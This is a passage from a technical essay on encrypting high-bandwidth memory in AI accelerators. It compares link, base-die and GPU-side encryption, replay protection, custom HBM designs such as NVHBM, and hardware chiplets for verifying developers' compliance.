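NVIDIA's products follow this division. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory chips outside the GPU package, and NVIDIA's release notes for the card describe encrypted transactions between the GPU and "external video memory DRAM" in confidential mode. The available evidence suggests that Blackwell GPUs with HBM store plaintext. The release notes do not explain the difference, but the reason is probably that anyone with the card can reach the wires on its circuit board.

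The RTX card is evidence that GPU-side memory encryption is possible in principle, since it is a Blackwell GPU that NVIDIA already ships and it encrypts traffic to its memory. Doing the same at HBM's much higher data rates is a separate engineering problem.

There is a strong case for relying on the package against ordinary attackers. A dishonest technician with an hour alone in a server room has better targets than an HBM stack, including the host's DIMMs. A company worried mainly about such a technician would gain more from locking the racks, screening staff and fixing the attestation problem than from encrypting HBM.

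Packaging gives less protection against people who can act before the package is sealed. Opening a finished package may well destroy it, but the factory that assembles it doesn't have to open it. A diagnostic port with contacts on the outside of the package would also bypass this protection.

Semiconductor Engineering's article recommends encrypting an accelerator's memory with a separate key for each tenant or task. Deleting the key makes any data the previous user left in memory unreadable, so the operator doesn't have to erase all of it. This is useful even if no one can probe the wires. The article's general rule is to decrypt data as close to the compute units as possible, which favours an engine on the GPU over one in the base die.

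### What the SL5 draft assumes and requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists, assumes a far more capable attacker. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They have a budget of up to $1 billion, and state-level infrastructure and access developed over decades. The draft lists physical intrusion and supply-chain compromise among the attack routes.

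A method that destroys ninety-nine GPUs before it works on the hundredth is useless to a technician, but such an attacker could afford it, because the hardware would cost a small part of $1 billion. The harder problem would be using the method on a GPU that holds the right weights. The draft puts these GPUs in an isolated part of the network called a Weight Enclave, inside a guarded facility where at least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone is there. Taking a GPU out of its server, opening it and returning it to service under those conditions would require several insiders, so planting something before delivery looks more promising.

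A planted tap would still have to get the weights out. The draft requires a physical limit on the data that can leave an enclave and shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. A tap might therefore have to store what it collects until someone removes the hardware from the building. These rules make the tap's recording much less useful, though they don't stop it from reading the weights.

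On the accelerator itself, the draft requires encryption of all data on "chip-to-chip interconnects", such as NVLink, UALink and custom fabrics. This almost certainly isn't meant to include the interposer link between a GPU and its own HBM, although a literal reading could include it because it also connects two chips. According to the draft, interconnect encryption protects data between accelerators, and all of its examples are links of that kind.

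For memory, the draft instead requires tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext, and it names accelerator memory as well as the compute cores. The mechanism depends on each organisation's risk assessment, and the response to tampering may include erasing sensitive data. The list of features that buyers must demand in contracts covers memory isolation, interconnect encryption, attestation, tamper protection, verified code and a hardware root of trust (the component that anchors a chip's identity and keys). Neither this list nor any other part of the draft includes encryption of HBM.

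The complete SL5 standard could still require HBM encryption. Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times, and Thiergart and colleagues intend the complete standard to build on existing government frameworks for high-security systems. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the kind of CPU protection that TEE.fail broke.

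Encryption could make the tamper rule easier to meet. On a Rubin GPU with plaintext HBM, the tamper protection would have to cover the GPU, the interposer link and, assuming eight stacks, 96 DRAM dies and eight base dies. With GPU-side encryption, the weights are in plaintext only on the GPU, so the protection would have to cover a much smaller area. With link encryption, it would still have to cover all 96 DRAM dies. With base-die storage encryption, it would no longer have to cover the DRAM dies, but it would still have to cover the interposer link and the base dies.

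### Who would attack the link and who would attack the DRAM dies

The interposer link is the weak point for an attacker with people in the factory that makes the interposer or assembles the package. Those people could add a tap to the link without altering a memory stack, so a customer who inspected only the stacks would find nothing wrong. The link is also the weak point for a state laboratory that has learned to probe a live GPU, if any has. Both attackers would get the weights in plaintext under base-die storage encryption, but only ciphertext under link encryption or GPU-side encryption.

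An attacker could get at data in the DRAM dies by seizing a machine that was running moments earlier, using a diagnostic port that reaches the stored data, or altering a DRAM die during manufacture. Link encryption does not stop any of these attacks. GPU-side encryption protects the stored weights from all of them. Encryption in the base die protects the weights only if the attacker cannot use the port or the seized machine to make the base die decrypt them.

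A technician with a $50 board can't realistically target the link or the DRAM dies inside the package, so the concern there is the host's memory. The SL5 adversary has the time and money to try attacking both the link and the dies, so encrypting only one would leave the other exposed.

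## What encryption on the GPU alone cannot do, and what a trusted memory stack adds

GPU-side encryption already keeps the weights secret everywhere outside the GPU, so cryptography in the memory stack has to offer some other benefit. A base die that shares a key with the GPU could hide which addresses the GPU reads, and could let the GPU tell current data from an old copy with little overhead.

Hiding memory addresses and detecting stale data are both difficult for a GPU on its own because ordinary DRAM is passive. It can't decrypt anything, so the GPU has to send it addresses in readable form, and the DRAM's replies to reads don't show how old the data is.

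A GPU can hide addresses and detect old data on its own, but both reduce performance. To hide addresses, it could use oblivious RAM (ORAM), which shuffles and re-encrypts data at every access so that the visible addresses no longer follow the ones the program requests. *ShieldCXL* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a fourfold slowdown for ORAM. To detect old data, the GPU could keep an integrity tree. In the same team's simulations, ordinary server memory with encryption and such a tree was 21.9 percent slower than unprotected memory.

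### Catching an old reply on the link

The GPU and the base die can count messages the way NVIDIA's CPU-GPU link does. They first agree on a secret key, using a separate protocol, and set their counters to the same value. The sender computes a tag for each message from the key, the message and the sender's count. The receiver checks the tag using its own count, and then both add one to their counts.

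Suppose an address in the KV cache holds the value 12 and both counters are at 500. The GPU reads the address, and the base die sends 12 with a tag computed from the key, the value and the count. The GPU computes the same tag and accepts the reply, and both counters move to 501. An attacker with a tap on the interposer link records the reply.

Later the GPU writes 30 to the same address. By the time it reads the address again, the counters have reached 900, and the base die sends 30 with a tag for count 900. The attacker blocks this reply and sends the recording instead. The GPU computes the tag for 12 at count 900. This doesn't match the recorded tag, which was for count 500, so the GPU rejects the reply. To get 12 accepted, the attacker would need the tag for 12 at count 900, which only a holder of the key can compute.

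With a passive memory and ordinary tags, the GPU would have accepted the old 12.

The counters must not run out, because a repeated count would make old messages valid again. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues calculate that a 64-bit counter lasts more than 500 years at one message per nanosecond. An HBM4 channel running at the standard's speed moves about one 64-byte block per nanosecond.

Requests also need protection, because an attacker can cause a stale read without touching any reply. Before a write, the memory controller sends a command that opens a row. If the attacker changes the row number, the new value goes to the wrong row, and the old value stays in place with its valid tag. SecDDR's encrypted checksum is meant to catch this attack.

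An attacker who drops a write puts the two counters out of step, so every later read fails its check. Turning a write into a read is harder to detect because both counters still advance. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues prevent this attack by using even counts for reads and odd counts for writes.

The receiver cannot tell a transmission error from an attack, and a lost message also puts the counters out of step. *Trusted computing system with enhanced memory*, the patent on an InvisiMem-like design, assumes that the link between two chips loses almost no messages. If the link does lose messages, the patent suggests adding sequence numbers so that the two ends can resynchronize their counters.

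### A few registers in place of a tree

With a protected link, the GPU can rely on the base die to fetch the current contents of the cells, and the link counter shows that the reply is new. The GPU therefore no longer needs to count its writes to each block or keep a tree to protect those counts.

Link counters need far less storage than a version number for each block of memory. According to *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), SGX keeps a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block, and these numbers take up 11 percent of storage and bandwidth. On a Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the same scheme would need 4.5 billion version numbers, or about 31 gigabytes, before adding any tags or a tree. Link counters for 256 channels, with one 64-bit counter in each direction, would need 4 kilobytes at each end.

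InvisiMem does not achieve all of this saving, because it still stores each block with a counter value that the processor needs to decrypt it. The counter value and tag together add 24 bytes to each 64-byte block. In the more compact of the patent's two layouts, two blocks of data take up three blocks of memory, so only two thirds of the memory holds data. That would leave 192 of Rubin's 288 gigabytes for data. The patent gives the memory utilisation as 91.66 percent because it counts the tags and counter values as useful contents.

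### An altered DRAM die

The protected link shows only that the base die has just sent the reply. If a DRAM die returns old data, the base die will send it on with a new, valid tag.

The stored tags in the InvisiMem patent do not prevent this. On a read, the logic layer checks only whether the block, its tag and its counter value match. A DRAM die with a hidden circuit could keep old copies of all three and return them later, and they would pass the check. The tag, as the patent describes it, also doesn't cover the address, so the die could pass the check with a block from a different address.

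The patent's design leaves the DRAM layers untrusted. This is reasonable for secrecy, since they hold only ciphertext, but the freshness of the data depends on them. The patent's argument that nobody can probe the TSVs without destroying the stack applies to an outsider with a probe, but not to a die that someone altered before assembly.

A base die could protect itself with its own tree, keeping the root there and the rest in the DRAM dies. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to move the tree to the memory side in this way. The extra reads would then stay inside the stack but still take up time in the DRAM.

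SecDDR has a lower-overhead defence that might also work in HBM. It keeps the tags in different chips from the data and relies only on the chips with the tags. If a data chip returns an old value, it doesn't match the current tag. An HBM designer could store each block and its tag in different DRAM dies, so that an attacker would have to alter both dies and coordinate the changes. Every read would then involve two dies. The HBM version is an extrapolation from SecDDR's design for memory modules.

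### The research on CPU memory

The idea comes from research on protecting CPUs. InvisiMem and ObfusMem, both presented at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture in 2017, assume that an attacker in a data centre can probe the wires between the processor and its memory. Both add the memory to the trusted computing base so that it can decrypt addresses.

InvisiMem was designed for the Hybrid Memory Cube, a stack of DRAM dies on a logic layer with a serial link to the processor. The link carries packets instead of low-level DRAM commands, and the memory controller is in the logic layer. All requests are the same size, so each read request carries 64 bytes of random data to make it look like a write. Replies are also all the same size. The two ends exchange 232 bytes, including tags and headers, for every 64 bytes of useful data.

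The patent reports simulations of a desktop-class Intel processor with 4 gigabytes of stacked memory, running 22 programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of CPU benchmarks. The protected system was 10.8 percent slower on average than one with unprotected ordinary DRAM, and 52.7 percent slower in the worst case. Since the unprotected stack was about 4 percent faster than ordinary DRAM, the protection slowed the system by roughly 15 percent.

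InvisiMem can also hide when the processor uses memory. To do this, both ends send packets at a constant rate and fill the gaps with dummy packets, which Aga and Narayanasamy call heartbeat packets. This raised the average slowdown to 14.2 percent and the energy overhead from 34 to 53 percent.

ObfusMem had a similar average slowdown, 10.9 percent. It encrypts commands and addresses but, as Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out, relies on integrity trees for data integrity, so it has only one of the two advantages.

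SecDDR brought replay protection to ordinary memory modules. An attacker can reach the wires between a module's chips, so a design that has to trust the whole module makes little sense. SecDDR protects only integrity and leaves addresses readable. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues also exclude attacks inside a chip package.

In simulations of four CPU cores with 16 gigabytes of memory, running SPEC CPU2017 and graph-processing programs, SecDDR with AES-XTS was less than 1 percent slower than encryption without replay protection. On average, it performed 18.8 percent better than a system with counter-mode encryption and an integrity tree. Part of that gain came from XTS, which doesn't need to fetch counters. When both systems used counter mode, the gain was 9.6 percent.

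An InvisiMem-style link on the same modules was 7.2 percent slower than SecDDR. Most of the gap came from a central buffer chip, which forces the module to run at a lower speed. Without that limit, the gap was 2.9 percent. All data in an HBM stack already passes through the base die, so this objection to memory-side checking is much weaker for HBM.

ShieldCXL is a newer version of the approach for servers whose main memory is all attached over CXL. In its threat model, the circuits in the CPU and the CXL memory controller are trusted, but the DRAM dies are not. The CPU and the controller encrypt and authenticate every packet they exchange, using synchronised counters. The wires between the controller and the DRAM are still exposed on the memory board, so Choi and colleagues put the board in a sealed case with sensors that trigger erasure of its keys.

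ShieldCXL sends dummy data only when the link is idle, and keeps 97.6 percent of the performance it has without dummies. In simulations of a CPU system, it was 4.7 percent slower than unprotected CXL memory and 9.16 times faster than ORAM on ordinary memory.

Like SecDDR, ShieldCXL separates encryption from integrity checking, but it does more on the memory side. The CPU encrypts the stored data, and the memory controller creates and checks the stored tags without needing the decryption key. A base die could likewise create and check tags while the GPU encrypts the data.

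These percentages are a poor guide to GPU performance. CPU programs often wait for a single read, and many read from scattered addresses, which is the worst case for a tree. A GPU running a large model has thousands of threads to work on while it waits, and it reads weights in long sequential runs. Added traffic should matter more to it than added delay, because inference often uses most of the memory bandwidth.

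InvisiMem's dummy data would reduce usable bandwidth more on HBM than on the Hybrid Memory Cube, because HBM uses the same data pins for reads and writes, while the Hybrid Memory Cube has separate wires for each direction. Sending 64 dummy bytes with every 64-byte read would take about half of HBM's bandwidth.

No published design seems to apply InvisiMem's link to a GPU and its HBM. The closest in subject is BOLT (2025), which uses an accelerator with HBM to build a lookup table that hides which entry a program reads. However, it treats the HBM as hard to observe because the memory channels are sealed in the processor's package. ShieldCXL makes the same assumption about a DRAM cache that it adds inside the CPU package. Both projects were concerned about address patterns but treated the in-package link as safe without cryptography.

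Some research designs for computing inside memory need trusted circuits on both sides of the memory bus, because the memory has to work on the data as well as store it. *YAVIN* (2026) lists several of these designs, including SecNDP and MemClave.

The hardware for a packet link to HBM is also getting closer. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) examines replacing the wide HBM interface with a die-to-die link and moving memory-controller functions to the base die. Standard HBM4 would be a poor fit for address encryption because the GPU sends the DRAM commands itself and expects replies after fixed delays.

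### What addresses reveal about a model

Someone watching the addresses and order of memory reads could learn much about a neural network's structure, including where one layer's weights end and the next layer's begin, how large each layer is and how often the GPU uses it. They could also estimate the length of the text from the growth of the KV cache.

Addresses could also expose what users write. A language model begins by looking up each token, a word or part of a word, in a table. The token determines the row, so an observer who knew the table's layout could recover part of the text from the addresses alone. The GPU's L2 cache would hide some repeated lookups, and processing many users' requests together would make it harder to tell who wrote the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, the addresses would also reveal which parts it used.

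The values of the weights are much safer. An ordinary dense model reads the same weights in the same order whatever their values are, so the addresses reveal nothing about those values. A thief could learn the shape of the model from the addresses but would still have to train it.

Hardware that skips zeros to save work is an exception. When Hua and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the number of accesses to intermediate results varied from 1.94 million to 2.24 million per image with one way of storing the data. Which results are zero depends on the weights as well as the image, so an attacker who could choose the images might learn something about the weights. But recovering hundreds of billions of weights this way looks impractical.

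Researchers working on secure AI accelerators mostly accept this leak. Hua and colleagues treat the network's structure as public, and Xuan and colleagues exclude physical side-channel attacks meant to discover it. A developer might disagree, since the structure of a leading model can be a valuable trade secret. But if the main concern is theft of the weights, hiding addresses adds little to GPU-side encryption. It matters more to an operator who has promised users that their text is private.

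### Inference: weights that stay the same

Freshness is easy to guarantee for weights during inference. They don't change, so if the memory key is new at each start, an attacker has no older version to put back. A tag that covers the address also stops the attacker from moving a block to a different address.

MgX extends this to several models in a row. The accelerator keeps a single counter on the chip, increments it whenever it loads a new model, and uses it as the version number for all the weights. Every block still gets its own encryption pad, because the pad also depends on the address. The accelerator stores no version numbers in memory, so it needs no tree to protect them.

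The tags can also take up little space. An 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block takes up an eighth as much space as the data, but one for every 4 kilobytes takes up only 0.2 percent as much, or about 0.6 gigabytes on a full Rubin GPU. With one tag per 4 kilobytes, the GPU would have to read all 4 kilobytes before it could check any of them. That suits weights, which the GPU reads in long runs, but would be wasteful for small scattered reads.

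Intermediate results do change, but predictably. MgX gives each one a version number that combines the current input's number with the layer's number. The version number has 64 bits, 8 of them for the layer, so the accelerator can process 2<sup>56</sup> inputs before it needs a new key.

Hua and colleagues tested MgX on a simulated version of CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator for image networks that runs on a reprogrammable Xilinx chip. Encryption and integrity protection slowed it by less than 1 percent, compared with 20 to 30 percent for general-purpose schemes. This result is more relevant to protecting weights than the CPU studies are, and MgX needs no cryptography in the memory. But CHaiDNN is far smaller and simpler than a data-centre GPU.

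The KV cache is harder to protect than the weights, because serving software constantly gives its memory to new requests. The GPU could keep a version number for each region of memory and add one whenever it reuses the region. A 100-gigabyte cache divided into 2-megabyte regions would need 50,000 numbers, or 400 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. This works only if the GPU writes each block once per use or keeps count of the writes. A protected link would need none of this bookkeeping, so a trusted stack has some advantage for the KV cache but almost none for the weights.

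### Training: weights that change at every step

Each training update changes the weights, and an attacker could replay the old versions. The accelerator can usually detect this without a trusted stack, because the weights normally all change together and can share one version number. MgX keeps that number on the chip and adds one to it after each update. At step 10,000, every weight should have version 10,000, so a copy from step 9,000 fails its check. The reported slowdown for training is also below 1 percent.

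This requires knowing exactly when the accelerator writes each block, which is much harder to guarantee on a GPU. An accelerator like CHaiDNN moves data to and from memory on a fixed schedule, but a GPU runs arbitrary programs, and its L2 cache writes a block back whenever it needs the space. If the cache writes out a half-finished block and later the finished one, the memory receives two values for that block during the same step.

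With counter mode, a mistake here damages secrecy as well as integrity, because encrypting both values under the same version number reuses a pad. The GPU can also reuse a pad if it keeps version numbers in memory without a tree, because an attacker can restore an old number before the GPU's next write. AES-XTS avoids pad reuse but does not let the GPU detect a replay.

Designers can manage version numbers more flexibly in several ways. Xuan and colleagues describe one earlier design in which software supplies the numbers, and another that protects whole tensors, the arrays that hold weights and intermediate results. A model that updates only some of its parts at each step could have a separate number for each part. With all of these approaches, the GPU's software or extra circuits on the GPU must keep every number correct.

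Link counters are simpler in this respect because they count messages regardless of what the program is doing, so they would work unchanged for weights, gradients, a KV cache or a scientific simulation. This generality is the best argument for an active base die, especially for training. But the GPU's owner then has to trust the maker of the base die and, unless the stack has further checks, rely on the DRAM dies to return current data.

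The value of replay protection depends on what an attacker would gain from a replay. Returning weights from one training step earlier would do little harm, since each step usually changes them only slightly. An attacker could sabotage an expensive training run by repeatedly restoring much older weights. Replays do not help a thief copy the weights, as long as the encryption never reuses a pad.

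## Memory controllers and computation moving into the base die

In standard HBM, the memory controller is on the GPU, so encrypting in the controller and encrypting in the base die happen on different chips. Several companies now plan to put the controller in the base die, where encrypting in the controller would also mean encrypting in the base die. Designers would still have to choose whether to encrypt data before or after it crosses the link between the GPU and the base die.

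A base die with room for a memory controller also has room for other circuits. Some of those circuits would need to read the data unencrypted, which they can't do if the GPU encrypts it.

### NVIDIA's NVHBM

NVIDIA announced NVHBM on August 26, 2026, as part of NVLink Fusion, its programme for connecting other companies' AI accelerators to NVIDIA's racks. With standard HBM, each of those companies puts a memory controller on its accelerator, whereas NVIDIA supplies NVHBM with a controller in the base die.

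A custom interface replaces the standard one between the two dies. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (2026), the custom interface has fewer wires than the standard HBM bus, and each wire runs faster.

NVIDIA promises that the design will have up to 30% more bandwidth per stack and 15% lower HBM power than HBM4E. In a technical post, NVIDIA says the PHY and its supporting circuits take up to 67% less area. The post gives the resulting gain in space for compute circuits as 25% in some passages and 30% in others.

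These figures are hard to check. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) accepts only the 67% figure, because that figure follows from the number of pins. HBM4E was not yet shipping in volume, and NVIDIA had not disclosed the baseline for the other comparisons. For scale, Cox's *Accelerate AI Workloads with Rambus HBM4E Memory Controller* (2026) gives that controller's top speed as 4.1 TB/s per stack. A 30% increase would bring that to about 5.3 TB/s.

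NVIDIA did not mention encryption in either announcement, and it does not appear to have described any for NVHBM in later public documents. The encryption arrangements discussed below are therefore options for such a design, and NVIDIA may have chosen any of them or none.

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, will be the first company to work with NVHBM. NVIDIA names Trainium4, an upcoming Amazon AI chip, as the first to support NVLink Fusion, but doesn't say that it will use NVHBM. Counterpoint Research links Trainium4 to NVHBM anyway, while TechRadar notes that Amazon has not named a chip. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, joined NVLink Fusion five days after the announcement and will offer it to its own customers, so more accelerators could follow.

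NVIDIA also plans to use the same technology in its own future GPUs but hasn't said which ones. The most likely is Feynman, due in 2028. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* reports that NVIDIA's roadmap lists HBM4 for Rubin, HBM4E for Rubin Ultra and custom HBM for Feynman. *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA* (2026), from the small Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, states that NVHBM is for Feynman and that all three large memory makers are involved. NVIDIA's announcements don't confirm either claim.

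An earlier heise online article, *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*, instead described custom HBM as a way for customers to move the base die's logic into their own processors. NVIDIA's August account is more reliable because it is more recent and comes from the designer. The controller stays on the GPU in Rubin, and probably in Rubin Ultra.

### Custom HBM from Marvell, Samsung and Micron

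NVHBM is one of several designs of this type. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) classifies it as a managed form of existing custom HBM.

In December 2024, Marvell announced its version, the *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*, with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as partners (Marvell, 2024). Marvell says it allows up to 25% more area for compute, 33% more memory capacity and 70% less power in the memory interface. It, too, frees the space by replacing the standard interface with a smaller one. Counterpoint Research considers the two architectures the same but says Marvell's specification is more detailed.

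Samsung presented a longer plan at Hot Chips 2026, a conference for chip designers. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes its three phases. Samsung would first shrink the interface and move the memory controller into the base die, and it says engineers are already adapting existing controllers for this. It would then fill the remaining space with sensors, self-test circuits, connections to extra memory, and small processing elements that compute on the data. In the last phase, which Samsung calls zHBM, the processor and the DRAM dies would form a single stack with no interposer.

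Micron's plan is less specific. Tom's Hardware reported that Micron was developing its customisable HBM4E with several customers.

Most customers will first be able to add their own logic to the base die with HBM4E. HBM4 base dies use more advanced manufacturing than earlier generations, but the memory maker still designs the base die in a standard HBM4 stack. Samsung limits its standard version to basic data and test functions. Some custom designs are based on HBM4, including one from Marvell, but a company that buys standard HBM4 can't add an encryption engine to it. According to TechRadar, Samsung and SK hynix began shipping HBM4E samples around the middle of 2026, and volume shipments should start in 2027.

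### Where the encryption goes when the controller moves

With the controller in the base die, the GPU sends the controller a request containing an address, instead of sending DRAM commands across the link. The controller issues those commands and returns the data.

If a company moves an existing controller and its encryption engine to the base die, data is encrypted in memory but crosses the interposer link as plaintext, even if the controller's data sheet hasn't changed.

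Protecting the link as well would require link encryption, which should be easier to add than on standard HBM. In standard HBM, data must arrive a fixed number of clock cycles after each command, and the format leaves little room for extra information. A link with a controller at the far end can use packets and allow reply times to vary, as CXL does. NVIDIA hasn't published NVHBM's link format, so whether it has room for authentication tags is unknown.

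Encryption adds no bytes if both ends keep synchronised counters, but tags add some. With a 12-byte tag for every 64-byte block, tags would take up 16% of the link's traffic. If the link is the bottleneck, NVHBM's 30% gain in bandwidth would fall to about 9%. One tag for every 512 bytes would leave a gain of 27%, but the GPU would have to wait for all 512 bytes before it could check any of them.

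Only GPU-side encryption would also keep plaintext out of the base die. It still works when the memory controller moves into the base die, but the encryption engine would take up some of the GPU area that NVHBM is meant to free.

GPU-side encryption has another advantage for companies like Amazon. On a future Amazon accelerator with NVHBM, NVIDIA would have designed the controller in the base die. If the base die handles plaintext, Amazon has to trust both NVIDIA's circuit and the company that manufactures it with the weights. A flaw in the controller could still corrupt or lose the weights if the accelerator encrypts them first, but it could not reveal them.

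Samsung's proposal to connect extra memory to the base die makes the engine's position even more important. This memory would probably sit outside the GPU package, where its wires are easier to reach, like those of the server DIMMs that researchers attacked in 2025. If the GPU encrypts the data, the base die could send the same ciphertext to the HBM or the extra memory. With link encryption alone, the base die would send plaintext to the extra memory unless the designer added another engine for that connection.

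If zHBM places the processor directly on the DRAM dies, there is no interposer link to protect and no separate base die to trust. An encryption engine on the processor would protect the stored data, and the wires from the processor into the stack would carry ciphertext.

### What the controller can do with ciphertext

Most of a memory controller's work doesn't depend on the contents of the data. It schedules reads and writes using their addresses, how long each has been waiting and which rows are open. It refreshes the cells by commanding the DRAM dies to restore the charge in each row before it leaks away. Samsung's proposed repair circuit keeps a list of failed cells and redirects their addresses to spare memory in the base die. All of this works equally well on plaintext and ciphertext. A self-test circuit writes its own patterns, so it doesn't need the GPU's data.

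Error correction also works on ciphertext. The controller calculates check bits from the bits it receives and stores both. If a stored bit later flips, the controller uses the check bits to find the error and restore the original ciphertext. Correction has to come before decryption, because one wrong bit of AES-XTS ciphertext scrambles 16 bytes of plaintext. GPU-side encryption ensures this order automatically, since the GPU decrypts the data after the controller corrects it.

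A newer kind of error correction is less compatible. In standard HBM, the DRAM dies contain some error correction, which adds to their cost. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing it and leaving all error handling to the memory controller. The controller would use a code that covers large blocks, with small checksums to detect errors quickly. It could also give more important data stronger protection.

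Varying the error protection by region would work with encryption. The GPU could label one region as weights and another as KV cache, and the controller would need only the labels. Whether the protection could also vary within a single number depends on the cipher. In bfloat16, a common format for weights, each number has 16 bits. Flipping the lowest bit changes the value by less than 1%, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it by a factor of 2<sup>128</sup>. A designer might therefore protect the exponent well and accept occasional errors in the lowest bits.

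Selectively protecting the exponent bits doesn't work with AES-XTS, because a flip in any ciphertext bit scrambles all eight 16-bit numbers in a 16-byte block. In counter mode, each ciphertext bit corresponds to the plaintext bit in the same position, so the controller could protect the exponent bits without knowing their values. But if the GPU also checks authentication tags, it will reject a block with even a harmless error, so accepting small errors means giving up exact integrity checks on that data.

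Partial writes are another exception. A GPU program may change only one two-byte number in a 16-byte block. Without encryption, the controller can merge the new number into the stored block. With AES-XTS on the GPU, it can't, because changing one number changes all 16 bytes of ciphertext. If the GPU doesn't have the whole block in its cache, it must read the block across the link, decrypt it, insert the number, encrypt it again and send it back. An engine in the base die could do all this without sending the block across the link. The difference matters little for inference on fixed weights, which the GPU only reads, but programs with many small, scattered writes could run more slowly with encryption on the GPU.

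### Computation in the base die

The processing elements in Samsung's second phase would take over some of the accelerator's calculations. This saves bandwidth when a calculation reads a lot of data and produces a small result.

Computation on the KV cache is a good example. For each new token, the GPU compares a vector (a list of numbers) with a stored vector for every earlier token, and each comparison gives a single score. With 100,000 earlier tokens and vectors of 128 two-byte numbers, the GPU has to read 25.6 megabytes. If the base die did the comparisons, it would send the GPU only 200 kilobytes of scores. A model repeats this many times in each layer.

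Ordinary GPU-side encryption rules out computation in the base die, because the base die would be multiplying AES ciphertext and the results would be meaningless. To allow it, the designer could give the base die the GPU's key, or use link plus storage encryption so that the processing elements receive plaintext. Either way, the base die becomes part of the trusted computing base.

A third approach lets the base die do some arithmetic without the key. The GPU hides each number by subtracting a secret pad, which it can recalculate later from its key and the number's address. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −45 becomes 55. If the numbers are 7 and 4 and their pads are 52 and 90, the base die stores 55 (from 7 − 52) and 14 (from 4 − 90).

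The GPU needs to compute 3 × 7 + 2 × 4, which is 29. The base die calculates 3 × 55 + 2 × 14 = 193 and returns the last two digits, 93. The GPU does the same sum on the pads, 3 × 52 + 2 × 90 = 336, and keeps 36. Adding 93 and 36 gives 129, and the last two digits are the correct answer, 29. This process reveals the multipliers 3 and 2 to the base die, but not the original numbers 7 and 4.

This method reduces memory traffic but not the GPU's work, because the GPU has to generate a pad for every stored number and do as many multiplications as before. That could still be worthwhile for inference, where memory bandwidth is often the limit. However, the method needs whole-number arithmetic, and it works for sums of products but not for steps such as finding the largest value. The multipliers may also be private. In the KV cache example, they are the entries of the new token's vector, which depends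 on the user's text.

Programmable processing elements also need protection from the software that controls them. *Memclave* (Choudhari, van Rissenbeck and Rossow, 2026) studies UPMEM, a commercial product that puts processors inside DRAM. The host computer programs these processors and shares their memory, so a compromised host can access the code and data inside. A base die with processing elements and a decryption key could have the same weakness. An attacker who loaded a program there might use it to read out the weights without probing the package.

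### Compression

A compression circuit shrinks data by using repetition and other patterns in it. Good encryption hides these patterns, so a base die that receives ciphertext can't compress it. A block of 64 zero bytes compresses to almost nothing, but its ciphertext looks like 64 random bytes and can't be shrunk.

In *Chiplet-Based Compressed LLC Cache & Memory Expansion*, a presentation from the compression company ZeroPoint Technologies, Shah (2024) suggests compressing data in GPU caches and HBM and claims this gives two to four times more capacity. Compression would probably save less space for models whose weights developers have already reduced to a few bits each.

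The solution is to compress the data before encrypting it. With GPU-side encryption, both circuits are then on the GPU, and compression saves bandwidth on the interposer link as well as space in the DRAM dies. In the other three designs, the base die has the plaintext and can compress it before storage, which saves space but not link bandwidth.

Compression can also leak information about the data, because an observer who sees the GPU send fewer bytes for a block can infer that the block contains many zeros or repeated values. Padding every block to one of a few fixed sizes would reduce this leak, but compression would then save fewer bytes.

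### Guaranteeable Memory

Governments may one day want AI developers to prove that they are keeping to agreed limits, for example on the size of a training run. For this purpose, *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie's paper for a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes putting an open-source "guarantee chiplet" (a small die that forms part of a larger package) beneath each HBM stack. The chiplet would monitor the traffic between the accelerator and its memory and sign statements about the accelerator's work.

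The chiplet could save copies of the memory, record the accelerator's instructions, or repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. In a spot check, the developer would first state which program is running. The chiplet would then pick a step at random, copy the inputs from memory, do the calculation itself and compare its answer with the accelerator's. It would only have to repeat a small fraction of the work, because a developer who often cheats is likely to fail some checks.

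The idea comes from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which lists several advantages of using HBM: it holds the state of the workload, every leading accelerator needs it, and it is hard to manufacture. A processor there would be simpler than most other parts of the system and easier to transfer between types of accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that checking the work of one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 main compute units would take about 1/192 of the GPU's computing power. Current HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, so the proposal depends on the kind of base die that Samsung describes.

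GPU-side encryption would defeat the spot checks, because the chiplet would copy the inputs, weights and results as ciphertext and couldn't repeat the calculation. It could still monitor addresses and the amount of traffic, and could probably distinguish training, which rewrites the weights, from inference, which only reads them. But the chiplet is meant to avoid relying on the accelerator, and an owner could alter the accelerator to add misleading reads and writes.

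Memory copies would still have some value. The chiplet could save a copy of the ciphertext, or a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. If an inspector later asked for proof, the developer could hand over the plaintext and encryption key for the inspector to check that they produce the same ciphertext. The copy would have to capture a single moment, but copying a 36-gigabyte stack at 2.75 TB/s takes about 13 milliseconds, and the GPU may change the data in that time. *Secure, Consistent, and High-Performance Memory Snapshotting*, by Cox, Yan and colleagues, describes SnipSnap, a system that uses DRAM inside a processor's package to take consistent copies without slowing programs down too much.

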